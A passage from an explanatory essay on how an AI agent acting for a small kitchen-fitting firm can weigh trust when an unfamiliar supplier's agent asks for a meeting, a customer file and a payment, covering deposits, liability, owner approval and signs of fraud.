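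Deposits could work well for ordinary trade between agents that have never met, since they require neither a long record nor a good opinion of the other side. They are less suitable when the victim may lose far more than the cheat gains. A stolen customer file might sell for 100 and do 5,000 of damage, so a deposit large enough to deter the thief could leave most of the loss uncovered. Somebody also has to judge disputes, and a dishonest agent might invent a breach to collect the other side's deposit.

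Legal liability can cover larger losses, because a court can order the agent's owner to pay for the damage. But the victim must first find the owner, which again requires reliable identification, and the owner must have money and be within the court's jurisdiction. Fault may also be difficult to prove, since Reid and colleagues point out that some failures emerge from the way several agents interact and can't be traced to a single mistake. Liability gives established companies a strong reason to supervise their agents, but it would have done little to deter the anonymous attacker who put the backdoor in XZ Utils.

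### A calendar slot, a customer file and a payment

Suppose an agent works for a small kitchen-fitting firm. An unfamiliar agent writes, says it represents a worktop supplier, and asks for half an hour of the owner's time next week. Later it asks for a customer's file, and finally for a payment of 800.

| Request | Worst likely result | What the firm's agent should do by default |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar slot | A wasted half-hour | Offer a few free times |
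| A customer's file | Permanent loss of a customer's privacy | Refuse the file and ask what the supplier needs |
| A payment of 800 | Money that the firm may never recover | Pass the request to the owner |

The agent can agree to the first request without checking anything, provided the owner lets it arrange meetings. If nobody turns up, the owner loses half an hour. If a useful meeting is worth 10 and a wasted one loses 2, trusting a stranger is worthwhile when the chance of a useful meeting is above about 17%. The agent should offer two or three time slots and not share the whole calendar, which would reveal where the owner will be and who they are meeting. It can mark the meeting as provisional, and should limit the total number of slots it offers to unfamiliar agents.

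Once the meeting is in the calendar, the supplier's agent writes that it needs the customer's file to prepare a quotation. The agent may be honest, but the file contains the customer's address, phone number, payment history and front door code. If the loss from a bad actor is 5,000 and the gain from helping is 10, even a 95% chance that the agent means well is far too low to justify sending the file. The earlier request for a meeting hardly changes this, because an honest supplier and a thief would both have made it.

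The calculation also ignores that the customer would bear most of the loss while the firm would get the gain. The firm's agent shouldn't risk the customer's privacy just because the odds look good. It can reply that it doesn't share customer files and ask which details the quotation requires. If the supplier needs only the worktop's dimensions, the agent can send them without a name or address, as long as the owner allows it to share measurements. If the supplier later needs an address for delivery, the agent can verify the supplier's identity, confirm that the owner has placed an order, and send only the address.

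This refusal is consistent with good faith, because the firm's agent would give the same answer to a supplier it believed was honest. It doesn't need to mention fraud. An honest agent can easily answer the question about dimensions, so if the other agent insists on the whole file without explaining why, the firm's agent has its first real reason for suspicion.

The supplier's agent then sends an invoice for 800 and asks the firm's agent to pay. Even if earlier exchanges went smoothly, the firm's agent should check that the invoice matches an order and that the account belongs to the supplier, using contact details from somewhere other than the invoice. It should then ask the owner before paying. ChatGPT's payment feature, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for some American subscribers, includes a similar approval step. The user reviews the merchant, items and total, then approves the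 purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The feature also gives the agent a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one.

The scan proves that the owner approved the payment, but not that the supplier is honest. An owner busy fitting a kitchen may approve a convincing invoice without reading it. The agent can point out anything unusual, such as an account number that differs from the one on the supplier's website. For a larger order, it could suggest that a third party hold the money until the worktops arrive.

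Not every payment needs this much care. If the owner has let the agent spend up to 20 a day on small expenses, it can pay a 5 delivery charge without asking, because the owner has already accepted that risk. If the supplier delivers good worktops on time, the owner might let the firm's agent pay similar invoices from that supplier automatically, up to a fixed amount. That permission should not extend to customer files, since delivering worktops on time is very little evidence of how well a company protects personal data.

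The firm's agent could also have reason to stop assuming good faith. Suppose the supplier's agent responds to the delay by claiming that the owner has already approved the invoice, then sets a ten-minute deadline. The owner denies having approved it. An honest agent might be misinformed about the approval, but a false claim combined with pressure is much more typical of fraud. The firm's agent should now stop negotiating, keep the messages, and ask the owner whether to cancel the meeting too.
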